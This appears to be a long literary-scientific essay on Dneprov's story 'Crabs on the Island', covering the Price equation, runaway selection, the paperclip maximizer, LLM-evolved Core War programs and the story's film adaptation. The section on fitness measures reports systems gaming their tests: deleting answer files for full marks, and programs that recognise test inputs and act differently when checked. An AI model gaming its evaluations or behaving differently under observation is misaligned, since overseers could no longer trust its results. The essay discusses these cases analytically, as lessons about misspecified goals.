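Copying errors made the crabs differ, and the fights determined which of them lasted. Cookling expected the survivors to be the ones he would have picked himself. He wanted a small, fast saboteur that eats enemy metal, but a crab's fitness depended on ingots, rivals, sunlight and the length of the night, and he had done nothing to tie fitness to his goal. In the first few days the fittest crabs were probably also the ones he wanted, since a fast crab reaches an ingot before a slow one, and that may be why he was so confident.

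### Small crabs, giants and a set of teeth

The small crabs that overran the island for a day look like a success, since soldiers could have carried dozens of them in one lorry. Losing their batteries saved metal and weight immediately and did them no harm until sunset, when they stopped. Stopping was probably only a small disadvantage at first, because while loose metal lay about, a crab lost some hours of work and started again at dawn. Once the crabs were eating each other, any crab that stopped for the night could be eaten.

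A crab without a battery is also a worse saboteur than it looks, because it stops moving after dark, when an enemy sentry could collect a whole swarm. So Cookling ought to have cared how the crabs fared at night, which the contest did test. But the prototype he had brought in the tenth crate was already small and had a battery, so by his own standard the contest left him with a worse weapon.

The giants did well on the island because they kept working after dark and won their fights, but they would be useless as saboteurs. A gunner could see one coming, and nobody could smuggle it across a border. If a giant weighs a hundred times as much as the prototype, each copy uses the metal of a hundred small crabs, so a swarm of giants would multiply far too slowly to strip a country in days. The crabs on the island competed only with other crabs, so being easy to spot and hard to smuggle did not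 count against the giants.

Cookling's death came from his own design rather than from selection. He built the first crab to go after metal, and the crabs were already raiding the food tins in the first days, before selection had had much time to work. Selection gave them bigger bodies and longer legs, but it may even have worked against their interest in his teeth. A set of metal teeth might weigh 20 grams, less than a hundredth of the metal in one prototype, and a crab that ate a neighbour would normally outcompete one that spent a day chasing the teeth. The chase makes sense only if the crabs were following a built-in rule to seek any amount of metal, however small, in a place where almost all the other metal was in crabs that could fight back.

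Cookling also designed the crabs' violent reaction to cobalt, so some of the story's horrors come from the crabs behaving as he specified, not from evolution getting out of hand.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American working in London, published an equation in 1970 that puts a number on this kind of mismatch. For one generation, and for crabs that pass their traits on unchanged, it reads:

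Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is any trait, w is fitness, and a bar means the average over the population. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with the trait, is positive if crabs with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The trait can be anything from eye colour to mating behaviour, as *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) notes, and it can help fitness, harm it or make no difference. So z can be a crab's usefulness to Cookling, even though his opinion of a crab does not affect whether it survives.

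Suppose half the crabs are small and half are giants, and Cookling marks them out of ten for usefulness. The marks and fitness figures are invented.

| | Share now | Usefulness (z) | Fitness (w) | w × z | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crabs | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 25% |
| Giants | 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 75% |
| Average | | 6 | 1 | 4 | |

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, or 4 − (6 × 1) = −2. Dividing by the average fitness of 1 leaves −2, so average usefulness falls from 6 to 4. Counting the crabs gives the same answer. A hundred small crabs leave 50 copies and a hundred giants leave 150, so the average usefulness of those 200 copies is (50 × 10 + 150 × 2) / 200 = 4.

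The head count works because the equation rests on one step, and everything else in it is rearrangement. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) gives that step as multiplying each type's present share by w / w̄ to get its share of the next generation.

An observer who counted only until dusk might get the two fitness figures the other way round. The covariance would then be +2, and average usefulness would rise from 6 to 8. If Cookling had checked in the late afternoon, he would have concluded that his experiment was going very well.

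A negative covariance does not mean that uselessness helps a crab. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), a covariance does not show what causes what. The trait may produce the fitness, the fitness may produce the trait, or something else may produce both. On the island, that something else was partly the battery, which kept the big crabs working at night, and the big crabs happened to be slow as well. This matters for repairing the experiment, because a small crab with a battery might have been both fit and useful.

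The short form of the equation also leaves out wear. The full version includes it in a second term, which covers every way offspring differ on average from their parents. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) calls this change during transmission. If each crab's copies are half a point less useful than the crab itself, that term is −0.5 and the average falls to 3.5 instead of 4.

The equation also cannot forecast the rest of the fortnight, because the fitness figures would change. The giants leave 1.5 copies each only while they have small crabs to eat. If the figures stayed the same, average usefulness would fall from 4 to 2.8 and then to about 2.3. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* makes the general point that the Price equation is a mathematical identity, true of any trait and any fitness, and cannot predict a trait's future course without further assumptions.

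### Four kinds of runaway

People who call the crabs a "runaway" process may mean several things. One is the runaway growth of the first five days, which would happen even if every copy were perfect.

After the ingots are gone, the crabs enter an arms race, in which each improvement on one side makes the other side's last improvement insufficient. The biologist Leigh Van Valen gave the idea its best-known form, the Red Queen hypothesis, in 1973. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisms have to keep evolving just to hold their place relative to the others, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. Similarly, a crab twice as heavy as its neighbours wins, but when all of them are twice as heavy, none has an advantage and the island supports half as many.

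The geneticist Ronald Fisher described runaway sexual selection. If some peahens prefer long tails, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters the preference, so the two traits end up in the same families. Each time long-tailed males win more mates, the preference spreads along with the tails, which makes long tails still more successful. This continues until the danger of a longer tail outweighs its advantage in mating. The giant crabs are a little like peacocks in having grown far past any practical size, but Fisher's process cannot start on the island because each crab has one parent and none of them chooses a mate.

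The story also shows runaway optimization, in which a process keeps improving on its own measure of success while moving away from what its maker wanted. Success here, though, means beating the crabs present at the time. A late giant would crush an early crab, but the average giant leaves no more copies than the average early crab did, and probably fewer.

If the enormous machine on the beach in Yankovsky's ending was the last crab, it had won every fight but had no metal left to copy itself with, so the race ended in failure even by the standard of fitness. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, in which a trait spreads because it helps its bearers against their rivals, and the population dies out as a result. Dneprov doesn't say whether other crabs survived, but the supply of metal was fixed and the crabs' bodies kept growing, which suggests that none did.

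### Wiener's war game and Bostrom's paperclips

Eighteen months after Dneprov's story appeared, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed a machine that plays a war game. He warned that if the rules for winning differ from what a country wants, the machine is likely to win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* highlights both passages for their similarity to later discussions of AI risk. In a 1964 passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, Wiener returned to the subject and described a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

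Cookling fits the warning loosely. Wiener's planners write down a rule for victory and get it slightly wrong, whereas Cookling wrote no rule and assumed that a fight between crabs already contained the right one. His mistake is easier to make because there is no document to check. He was also better placed than the apprentice, because for one night the small crabs lay motionless all over the island, and he could have put as many as he liked in an empty crate and waited for the ship.

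The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more extreme case in 2003, the paperclip maximizer. Programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People are at risk because they are made of usable material, not because the machine is hostile to them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the assumption behind the example, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, becoming more intelligent would not in itself make a machine give up paperclips for a worthier goal.

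Cookling's death resembles this closely. The crabs had no hostility toward him, but he had metal in his mouth. They also became more powerful without acquiring better aims. But each crab only reacts to metal it can detect and has no plan for the island. The best evidence is Bud's survival. A human body contains about four grams of iron, which a machine trying to maximize the number of crabs would eventually have taken. Such a machine would also have planned ahead, kept the ship away until it was strong enough to seize it, and stopped its copies from wasting metal on one another. The crabs do none of this because none of them aims to maximize the total number of crabs. Each seeks metal for itself, and the total is whatever results. Dneprov's story therefore differs from that of the paperclip maximizer, in which one machine pursues the wrong goal very well. His story has many machines, and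 their rivalry pushes their design somewhere nobody chose.

### When a fitness measure misses its target

Engineers have run into Cookling's problem on computers for decades. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate designs, varies them at random and selects among the results. The researcher usually writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each design, and the program breeds from the high scorers. This is artificial selection, with a formula in place of a breeder's judgment. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprises, received 90 and published 32. They thought the most common kind of surprise was probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

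In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to evolve ways of moving over land. He scored each one on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims had to let every creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures for jumping and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that stood still. So he changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The jumps seemed to improve almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he found a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled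 head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by the number of tests passed. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Another experiment scored versions by how closely their output matched a set of stored answers. One version deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring routine to give full marks to that version and all its competitors.

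Each of these cases involves an explicit formula with a loophole. The closest parallel to the island is an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, because he tried to impose his wishes on programs that were also competing to reproduce. He wanted to stop his self-copying programs from getting faster. After each mutation, he paused the run, tested the mutant by itself, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones. The programs then only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed, so some passed the test by luck and ran fast afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each family line during the run and deleting any program that copied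 itself faster than its ancestors.

Cookling might have had the same trouble if he had tried to keep his crabs small by weighing them at noon and scrapping the heavy ones. Crabs that fed in the afternoon would have passed, even with no information about the weighing.

Another of the reports involves no faulty test. Evolving programs often fill up with junk code that does nothing, which is called bloat. The junk does not improve a program's score, but random changes to it do no harm, so a bloated parent has more undamaged offspring. The result is huge, slow programs that hardly improve any more. Lehman and colleagues remark that evolution here has its own "agenda", a figure of speech for the gap between fitness and the designer's goal. A bloated program may be the closest digital equivalent of the giant crab, because it is also big, hard to damage and useless to the person who started the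 run.

The collection is weak evidence of how often this happens. The organisers asked for surprises and chose the best ones, and nobody sent in the runs where a sensible score produced a sensible design. In the same stories, the researchers eventually got what they wanted. Sims got creatures that walked and swam, and GenProg repaired programs once its tests had been fixed. The researchers did this by looking at what had evolved, changing the test and starting again, which is easy on a computer.

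### Programs that fight each other

Most of these creatures took their tests alone. Kumar and colleagues studied what happens when the test is a fight, as on the island. They used Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one block of memory and try to crash each other. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponent's code. It can run at several points in memory at once, called threads, and it loses a thread when that thread reaches a "stop" instruction. A warrior dies when it has no threads left.

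A language model handled mutation by writing new warriors and altering old ones. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and larger models did not clearly do better in early tests. A separate program ran the battles, grouped warriors by how many threads they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best in each group so that one early success could not crowd out everything else.

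The score combined survival with killing. A battle between N warriors that lasted T steps was worth N points, with N/T awarded at each step and split equally among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors killed the other exactly halfway through, the winner got 1.5 points and the loser 0.5, which happen to be the fitness figures of the giant and the small crab in the example above.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors that people had written, using 1,000 rounds of alteration for each. A warrior that the model wrote in one go, with no evolution, beat 1.7 per cent of the human designs on average. Of the human designs, 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one of the evolved specialists. But the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them; it had become good at beating the one opponent it trained against.

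Cookling's giants trained against other crabs, and he meant to send the winner against an army. If a warrior that has learned to beat one program usually loses to another program in the same game, a crab's victories on the beach are weak evidence of how it would do against tanks and sentries.

The researchers then changed the opponents. In each new round the model had to produce a warrior that could defeat the champions of earlier rounds, with all of them in memory together. They ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human designs that had played no part in the evolution. The evolved warriors beat or tied with a growing share of the human designs as the rounds went on. One of the best defeated about 80 per cent of them.

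The number of past champions a newcomer had to face also mattered. When it faced only the latest one, the runs produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With a history of ten champions, there were 77 per cent fewer. Nothing on the island preserved earlier types of crab for newcomers to face. Once the giants had eaten the last small crab, they no longer needed to be able to cope with small ones, and their descendants could have lost that ability without anyone noticing. Cookling had ten empty crates and could have kept some crabs of each type in them to release later.

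Warriors with many threads and a small footprint in memory did best on average. An opponent has to stop every thread to kill a warrior, so having a thousand threads makes it hard to kill, as great size would. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread widely through memory did better. The researchers caution that these averages are rough, since a score depends on who the opponents were. They had also sorted the warriors by thread count and spread through memory, so the search was bound to try a wide range of both, but warriors earned points only by outliving others. A programmer who had hoped for elegant, economical killers would have been disappointed by warriors with a thousand threads, as Cookling was by his giants.

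The separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as ever. If crabs worked the same way, a second island might also have produced giants, but with different insides. But the drift was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs.

Kumar and colleagues were better placed than Cookling because they wanted good fighters and scored programs on how well they fought. They still had to adapt the Core War software to deal with loopholes that the model's programs exploited, such as numbers that grew exponentially to enormous sizes.

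### Could someone have steered the crabs?

Bud replies to Cookling that people could have directed the crabs' evolution, for instance towards mining. Much work by farmers and chemists supports him. A modern meat chicken grows several times as heavy as a 1950s chicken did in the same number of weeks, mostly because of breeding. In 1959, a year after Dneprov's story, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. Some of the pups were eager for human company within ten generations, and Cookling had time for about fifty.

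The directed evolution of enzymes is even closer to what happens to the crabs, since nobody needs to understand the design. A chemist makes random changes to the gene for an enzyme, has bacteria produce thousands of variants, tests them, and repeats the process with the best. Frances Arnold, an American chemical engineer, pioneered the method in the 1990s and shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Manufacturers now use enzymes evolved this way to make medicines and laundry detergents.

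Random errors can therefore serve a human purpose, but in all these cases a person decides what reproduces. A chicken that killed its rivals would still reproduce only if the breeder chose it, and an enzyme cannot copy itself. Cookling let the crabs copy themselves, so their fights would have affected which crabs reproduced, whatever he chose. In the example with equal numbers of small crabs and giants, he would have had to destroy two out of every three new giants to keep average usefulness at 6. That would lower the giants' fitness to 0.5, the same as the small crabs', and reduce the covariance to zero. To raise average usefulness, he would have had to destroy more, and the giants would presumably have been the hardest to destroy.

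A cleverer breeder would use zinc as the reward, since no crab can build a copy without it. Suppose the men locked up all the zinc and gave a crab enough for one copy each time it delivered ten kilograms of copper from a mine. Crabs that delivered more copper could then make more copies, so selection would favour the behaviour the designer wanted. This is probably the best version of Bud's idea, and it needs no control over the crabs' design.

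The zinc scheme would still be subject to what Lehman and colleagues, borrowing from enzyme chemists, give as the first rule of directed evolution: "you get what you select for". Chemists often cannot test for the property they want, so they screen for something easier to test and end up with an enzyme that does well on that test. The zinc scheme selects for putting copper on a scale. A crab could dig the copper out of rock, but robbing another crab on its way to the scale would be quicker. Cutting up a neighbour for its copper wire would also be quicker, and would yield some zinc, making the reward unnecessary. The breeder would have to keep the crabs apart, weigh only ore, and keep watching for new ways to cheat.

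Poultry breeders have a partial answer to the robbery problem. Hens crowded into cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and selecting the best individual layers can favour bullies. A breeder can instead select whole cages of related hens by their combined output, so that a bully hurts its own chance of being selected when it injures its cage-mates. A breeder of mining crabs could do the same by giving zinc to the pen that delivered the most ore, since a pen full of cannibals would deliver very little.

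Bud is therefore right that selection could have produced something other than giants, provided somebody controlled the copying and checked each generation. But selecting crabs by weighing ore would not have protected Cookling's metal teeth, because a crab that attacked him would pass as easily as one that didn't. The breeder would need a separate test for that, perhaps using a set of metal teeth on a long stick, and would have to scrap every crab that attacked it. Given Ofria's experience, the breeder would also be wise to make the stick look as much like a man as possible.

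## What the story blames: war, the engineer or the machines

Bud says that people could have bred the crabs for mining, which implies that the fault lies with the Admiralty that wanted a weapon and the engineer who agreed to make one. Other readers have been more interested in the machines than in the war. Some have enjoyed the story as a picture of what cybernetics might do, while others have taken it as a warning that self-copying machines will escape their builders' control.

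### The case against war

Several details support reading the story as an anti-war pamphlet. The Admiralty sent the expedition, both men have served in uniform, and Cookling intends the finished crab to leave an enemy army without guns. Bud also reflects that able people use their reason to harm others, which is the closest Dneprov comes to stating a moral.

The portrait of Cookling supports the same reading. Dneprov gives him a thick red neck, greasy palms and an "obnoxious habit of laughing" whenever he knows something others don't. On landing he pulls off his shirt and tells Bud to undress too, because "there's no civilization here". His one good quality is that he "worked like a bull". He resembles the fat, grinning Western warmongers that Soviet cartoonists had been drawing for years.

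But Bud is a military man too, and the crabs leave him alone. They kill Cookling because he has metal teeth, and they would have killed him whatever his profession or his views on war.

Inventors killed by their own inventions were about to become familiar figures in Soviet fiction. In *Syuzhet i fantazm* ("Plot and Phantasm"), an essay on how Soviet science fiction stories work, Konstantin Frumkin (2018) describes a formula that dominated by the 1960s, which he calls "payment for a discovery". The plot follows the moral and social harm caused by a breakthrough, and the inventor is often a victim, like Faust and the sorcerer's apprentice. Frumkin argues that Soviet writers seldom used the formula before the 1950s, partly because official ideology demanded optimism. In the earlier stories the harm was minor and often comic. In a 1945 story by Vladimir Nemtsov, scientists try to tune a device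 that steers locusts by radio and attract a cloud of biting horseflies instead.

According to Frumkin, the classic later story appeared when writers let the consequences spread from the testing ground to society. "Crabs on the Island" came out during this change and has features of both kinds of story. Everything happens on a testing ground, but the experiment kills a man, and at supper Cookling talks about whole armies and all the metal on Earth.

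Frumkin also distinguishes harm caused by bad luck from harm that is part of the invention. In a story by Ilya Varshavsky, a man uses last year's calendar to plan his girlfriend's journey through time and sends her to yesterday by mistake. Luck plays a much smaller part in Cookling's death, since he designed the crab to seek metal.

### A picture of cybernetics

The first half of Dneprov's story fits quite well into an older type that Frumkin calls the demonstration, in which the plot exists to show off a marvel. Frumkin's examples include the Strugatsky brothers' "Spontaneous Reflex", also from 1958, in which a robot runs wild until bulldozers pin it and someone switches it off, and the scientists look forward to plenty of interesting work. The form suited a popular science magazine, and Dneprov follows it by having the crates opened one by one, letting the crab warm up on the sand for two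 minutes, and giving Bud the questions a reader would ask.

The original illustrations fit this reading too, since they apparently show the experiment but not the war it was for. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter on early fiction and speculation about self-copying machines, reproduces three of them. They show the landing, with the first crab and its metal "food", then the arms race among the crabs, and finally the big crab killing the inventor.

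The Strugatskys combined the two readings in their 1968 preface to *The Molecular Cafe*, presenting the story both as an attack on war and as a picture of what cybernetics could do. Their opinion carries some weight because they wrote the same kind of fiction and bibliographers credit them with editing the anthology, although Big Sky Library notes that the book itself names no editor. But they were introducing a Moscow publisher's book to foreigners, and this was also the safest thing to say, because it treats cybernetics as a good tool and blames the people who use it.

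The two readings are easy to combine because both leave out the question of whether the machine itself might be at fault. Cookling's unpleasantness supports both. Anyone who wanted to advertise cybernetics would be unlikely to choose a robot that kills its maker, unless the maker seemed to deserve it.

In the Soviet writer Dmitry Bilenkin's later story "The Fourth Derivative" (1976), as Frumkin retells it, an artificial intelligence that protects the Solar System from the side effects of starships forbids a launch for the sake of the crew's safety. The AI's designer is confident that even this is ultimately an ordinary engineering problem. Cookling shows the same confidence when he tells Bud that a secret code could stop the crabs at the border, but he dies without having built one.

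### An Admiralty without a country

Dneprov never names the enemy or the country that sent the two men, and the clues to the men's nationality in the Mir translation conflict. The mention of an Admiralty suggests Britain, since the American navy came under a Navy Department. But Bud sounds American, and Cookling pretends to have forgotten "that English scientist", which one Englishman would be unlikely to say to another. Cookling pays the sailors from "a wad of notes" in an unspecified currency.

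This vagueness suits the anti-war reading, since the story could be about any Western navy. It also let a Soviet author show science doing harm without involving a Soviet scientist. The Strugatskys used foreigners in a similar way in "The Man from Pasifida" (1962), where a swindler in a metal suit convinces American officers that he has come from the depths of the ocean. The runaway robot in their 1958 story belonged to Soviet scientists, and its rampage ended with bulldozers and an off switch. Two stories by other writers are limited evidence, but they suggest that Soviet fiction could show a Soviet robot doing only so much harm.

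Readers who mainly admired the cybernetics could blame the failure on the setting and suppose that a better society would have had Bud's mining crabs. The setting matters least to the warning about machines, because the crabs respond to metal, sunlight and one another, and would have behaved the same way in a Soviet experiment.

### Machines that get away from their maker

English-language readers often leave out the war or treat it as background. Larque Press mentions the crab's military potential but concludes that "playing Mother Nature is not for the ill equipped". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* says that the experiment works, though not as its inventor envisaged. Sokol's summary goes furthest, with the robots replicating beyond the island.

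Larque Press blames Cookling's preparation, which implies that a better-prepared engineer might have kept control. The story would be a warning about self-copying machines in general only if no maker could have controlled them.

The story gives this stronger claim only limited support. Cookling designed the crab and can explain every part of it, so his trouble comes from carelessness about everything else. He sent the only ship away for twenty days, brought nothing that could stop a large crab, and went to the island with metal teeth even though the crabs eat metal. His death shows what can happen to a maker who takes no precautions, and the crabs never leave the island.

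Cookling's death depends on the crabs' copying, their unsupervised contest and their appetite for metal. War is only his reason for setting all this up. If he worked for a mining company but still left the crabs to fight it out, the giant crab would still come for his metal teeth. If his false teeth were porcelain, he would probably survive, though his weapon would be useless. And if the crabs came from a factory and couldn't copy themselves, he would face only a few ten-pound machines that Bud could kick onto their backs.

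That settles the cause, but not who or what is to blame. If a man buys a tiger to frighten burglars and it eats him, the tiger's appetite is the cause, but people will still ask why he brought it into the house. A reader can accept both the anti-war reading, which explains why anyone would release such a machine, and the warning about machines, which explains what happened next. The warning is harder to reconcile with the Strugatskys' cheerful view of cybernetics, because machines in a peaceful mine would copy themselves in the same dangerous way.

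### Václav Mergl's "Krabi"

The Czech animator Václav Mergl moved the blame back towards people in his 1976 film *Krabi* ("Crabs"). Národní filmový archiv's (the Czech national film archive's) record *Krabi* lists it as an animated science fiction short adapted from Dneprov's story, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Mergl, Václav* gives its length as eleven minutes.

Besides making films, Mergl was known for his collages and tangled pen drawings. His earlier art had got him into trouble with the authorities in the years after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. In 1970 he made *Laokoon*, about astronauts who carry home a man-eating amoeba disguised as jewels. It won a prize at the Annecy festival, but he then had to stop making such films for five years and worked on a children's series.

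Dneprov's name helped Mergl to start again. Liptáková (2023) writes in *Animovaný film a pochybnosti kozmického veku*, a study of scepticism about technology in three of Mergl's films, that *Krabi* was partly "protected" because it was science fiction and had a Soviet source. Mergl worked from a 1961 Czech translation and animated the film mainly with flat cut-out figures at the Prométheus studio, where he was not on the staff. In 1977 the film won a prize at a festival of Czech and Slovak films in Bratislava and the international jury's main prize at Oberhausen in West Germany.

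In the film, Cookling is a small, fat engineer with a wide, frightening grin. Bud is a tall, frowning soldier who spits on the crabs and breaks them. Liptáková remarks that the first crabs look a little like today's robot vacuum cleaners. Some later ones have parts that resemble weapons, others look like insects, and the last is a giant with an empty stare.

Mergl follows Dneprov fairly closely until the engineer switches the giant off and goes to sleep. He dreams of crabs eating an enemy's machines. Lightning restarts the giant, which kills him for the metal in his dentures. The soldier strips naked and escapes in a rubber dinghy. The giant can find no more metal, so it eats itself until it explodes.

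The off switch changes the argument, because Mergl's engineer has the giant under control until lightning restarts it, while Dneprov's never does. Taken literally, this makes a weaker warning, since Mergl's engineer could have saved himself by destroying the machine before he went to sleep. Lightning that wakes a lifeless body also recalls the *Frankenstein* films, and this shifts attention from what the contest produced to the man who made a monster and fell asleep beside it.

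The explosion, on the other hand, resolves something that Dneprov left open in the scene on the beach. The machines reproduce by consuming metal, and the winner of the contest consumes its own body as the last supply.

Liptáková calls the soldier's escape a complete humiliation. The escape is also sensible, because buckles and buttons are often metal and rubber isn't. A soldier who survives by giving up his uniform and everything in its pockets has disarmed himself, and that may be a better anti-war image than anything in Dneprov's text.

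Dneprov only mentions the engineer's dream, but Mergl builds a scene from it. People work a yellow control tower full of twisted machinery behind glass. Some of Mergl's collages appear briefly, including *Screaming Woman* (1974), in which human skin has turned into something like sheets of coloured plastic. Liptáková thinks the faces in these collages show what atomic weapons and similar inventions might do to human beings. The scene restores the war that the magazine's artist had apparently left out.

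### The engineer as Arendt's plumber

Liptáková interprets the film through "The Conquest of Space and the Stature of Man", a 1963 essay by the political thinker Hannah Arendt. Arendt argued that modern scientists have stopped trusting their senses and work from instrument readings. They can state their results in mathematics but not in everyday language, so in one sense they do not understand what they are doing. Technicians, whom Arendt called plumbers, then build machines from those results and bring the confusion into ordinary life.

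People come to handle the Earth as if they stood outside it, at what Arendt called the Archimedean point. If they looked at themselves from there, they would see something like laboratory rats. Arendt also thought that a scientist, purely as a scientist, does not even care whether the human race survives.

In Liptáková's reading, the grinning engineer is the plumber and the soldier is the layman with common sense. Mergl drew the crabs' insides as a mass of cables and components, much as in his pen drawings, and Liptáková takes them to represent technology that ordinary people can no longer follow. The lightning suggests that the crabs are still subject to forces outside the human world. But people remain responsible, because they chose the crab's shape and metal diet and set it copying itself. Mergl said that the crabs show human destructiveness.

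This interpretation suits the film better than the story. Dneprov's crab is simple enough that Cookling gets Bud to understand it in plain words within a day or so. The things that decide the contest, such as a crab's size or its stopping at sunset, are visible from the beach. Cookling fails to foresee the giants because he hasn't thought about what a long series of simple fights will favour, not because mathematics obscures it. Arendt's remark about survival fits him much better, since he puts off Bud's question about crabs that come home.

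Czech audiences watching the film in 1976 could also take Cookling for one of their own officials, whereas Soviet readers in 1958 could take him for a foreign officer. Czechoslovakia's rulers, like the Soviet ones, favoured engineers, and Liptáková sees the film's caricature of the engineer as a criticism of that attitude. The critic Stanislav Ulver saw a totalitarian dislike of individuality in the film's many identical crabs. The story's Soviet authorship could reassure the censors.

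### Where other writers put the blame

Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, blames nobody in particular. In Butler's account, people improve machines because better ones are useful, and so breed their own successors. In time, he wrote, people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed, in a serious tone, that every machine be destroyed immediately.

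Butler's letter deals with human dependence on machines, which Dneprov's story leaves out. Nobody on the island needs the crabs, so Bud can sail away from them, but a country that lives by its machines cannot abandon them. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds this idea in a lot of later fiction and can document Butler's influence in one case, because E. M. Forster acknowledged it. In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Their world ends when the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down.

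In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), by the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy, the machines judge humans. Gulliver, now a ship's surgeon in the First World War, reaches a world of peaceful, intelligent machines that build one another and speak in musical notes. They regard organic life as a disease. Dneprov's story has no such outside view of human beings, because the crabs have no opinions. Its only judge of Cookling is Bud, who already disliked him before they landed.

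In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but people control the formula for the robots' living material, which exists only in a document in a safe. When the robots rise and surround the last people alive, the document is all those people have to bargain with. Cookling has no similar means of control, because his crabs copy one another's bodies and don't need a written formula.

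In 1929 the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that build copies of themselves and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He expected this competition to drive some of them towards other stars, but the machines on Dneprov's island have no such way out. Bernal also thought people would let artificial life evolve freely only "for experimental purposes". Cookling runs an experiment of this kind but forgets that he is living on the island where it takes place.

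Some writers imagined self-copying weapons that worked. In A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), human explorers defeat an intelligence the size of a galaxy by building a torpedo factory that reproduces itself. Their plan is close to Cookling's, and it succeeds because the plot requires the heroes to win.

The story most like "Crabs on the Island" is Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953). *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds "echoes" of it in Dneprov, but a resemblance doesn't show that he had read it. Late in a long war between East and West, the Western side builds killer robots to avoid defeat. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so the designers leave them to build more robots on their own, and eventually the robots design new types. One type looks like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy bear, and real soldiers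 take pity on them and let them in.

Dick's designers are about as guilty as Cookling, though they have the excuse that they were losing. Dick adds deception, since his robots get close to their victims by winning their sympathy, while the crabs walk openly towards metal. His robots also improve by design, whereas the crabs change only through bad copying. At the end, the hero discovers too late that the different types of robot have begun to make weapons against each other, a fight between machines that Cookling makes the starting point of his experiment.

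The machines in Dick's "Autofac" (1955) are automatic factories, not weapons. They supplied people during a war and keep supplying them afterwards, using up raw materials that the survivors need. Nobody can switch them off, so the survivors pile up tungsten, which the factories are short of, to make two factories fight over it. Cookling uses cobalt on his crabs in much the same way. Both tricks start a war among machines, but neither gives the people who tried it what they wanted. Dick's story ends with a damaged factory firing out seeds that grow into new factories, perhaps even in space.

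In "Autofac", the fault lies in an instruction with no end date. The factories do harm by supplying the goods they were built to supply, and for a time people were glad of those goods. Dneprov's crabs, by contrast, never do anyone on the island any good.

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) reverses the result of Dneprov's contest. A spaceship lands on a planet where machines left by earlier visitors have been evolving for millions of years. The large, clever machines have died out, leaving tiny, simple ones that resemble metal flies. Each is almost helpless alone, but they gather into clouds when threatened. The clouds' magnetic fields can wipe a person's memory, and even the crew's most powerful armed machine can't defeat them.

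Dneprov and Lem disagree about size partly because they disagree about energy. Dneprov's small crabs lose because they stop at dusk, while Lem's flies live on sunlight and need very little of it. Geometry supports Lem's view, because the area of a crab's mirror, like the strength of its legs, grows more slowly than its weight. A crab doubled in every dimension gets half as much sunlight per kilogram. If everything on the island ran on sunlight, the giants ought to run short first, unless they had another source of energy, such as the zinc in their victims.

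Lem's flies also cooperate, which the crabs never do. If a giant weighs as much as a hundred small crabs, that many acting together by daylight might have cut it up, but the small crabs also fed on one another.

Nobody alive is to blame on Lem's planet, because the makers of the first machines are long gone and the flies don't intend harm. The crew wants revenge but has no sensible target for it, and Rohan, the officer from whose point of view Lem tells most of the story, comes to think that people should leave the planet alone. Bud makes a similar decision on a smaller scale when he tells the captain not to bother loading the giant crab, although, unlike Lem's crew, he knows who put the first one on the sand.

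## Whether the parable applies to artificial intelligence

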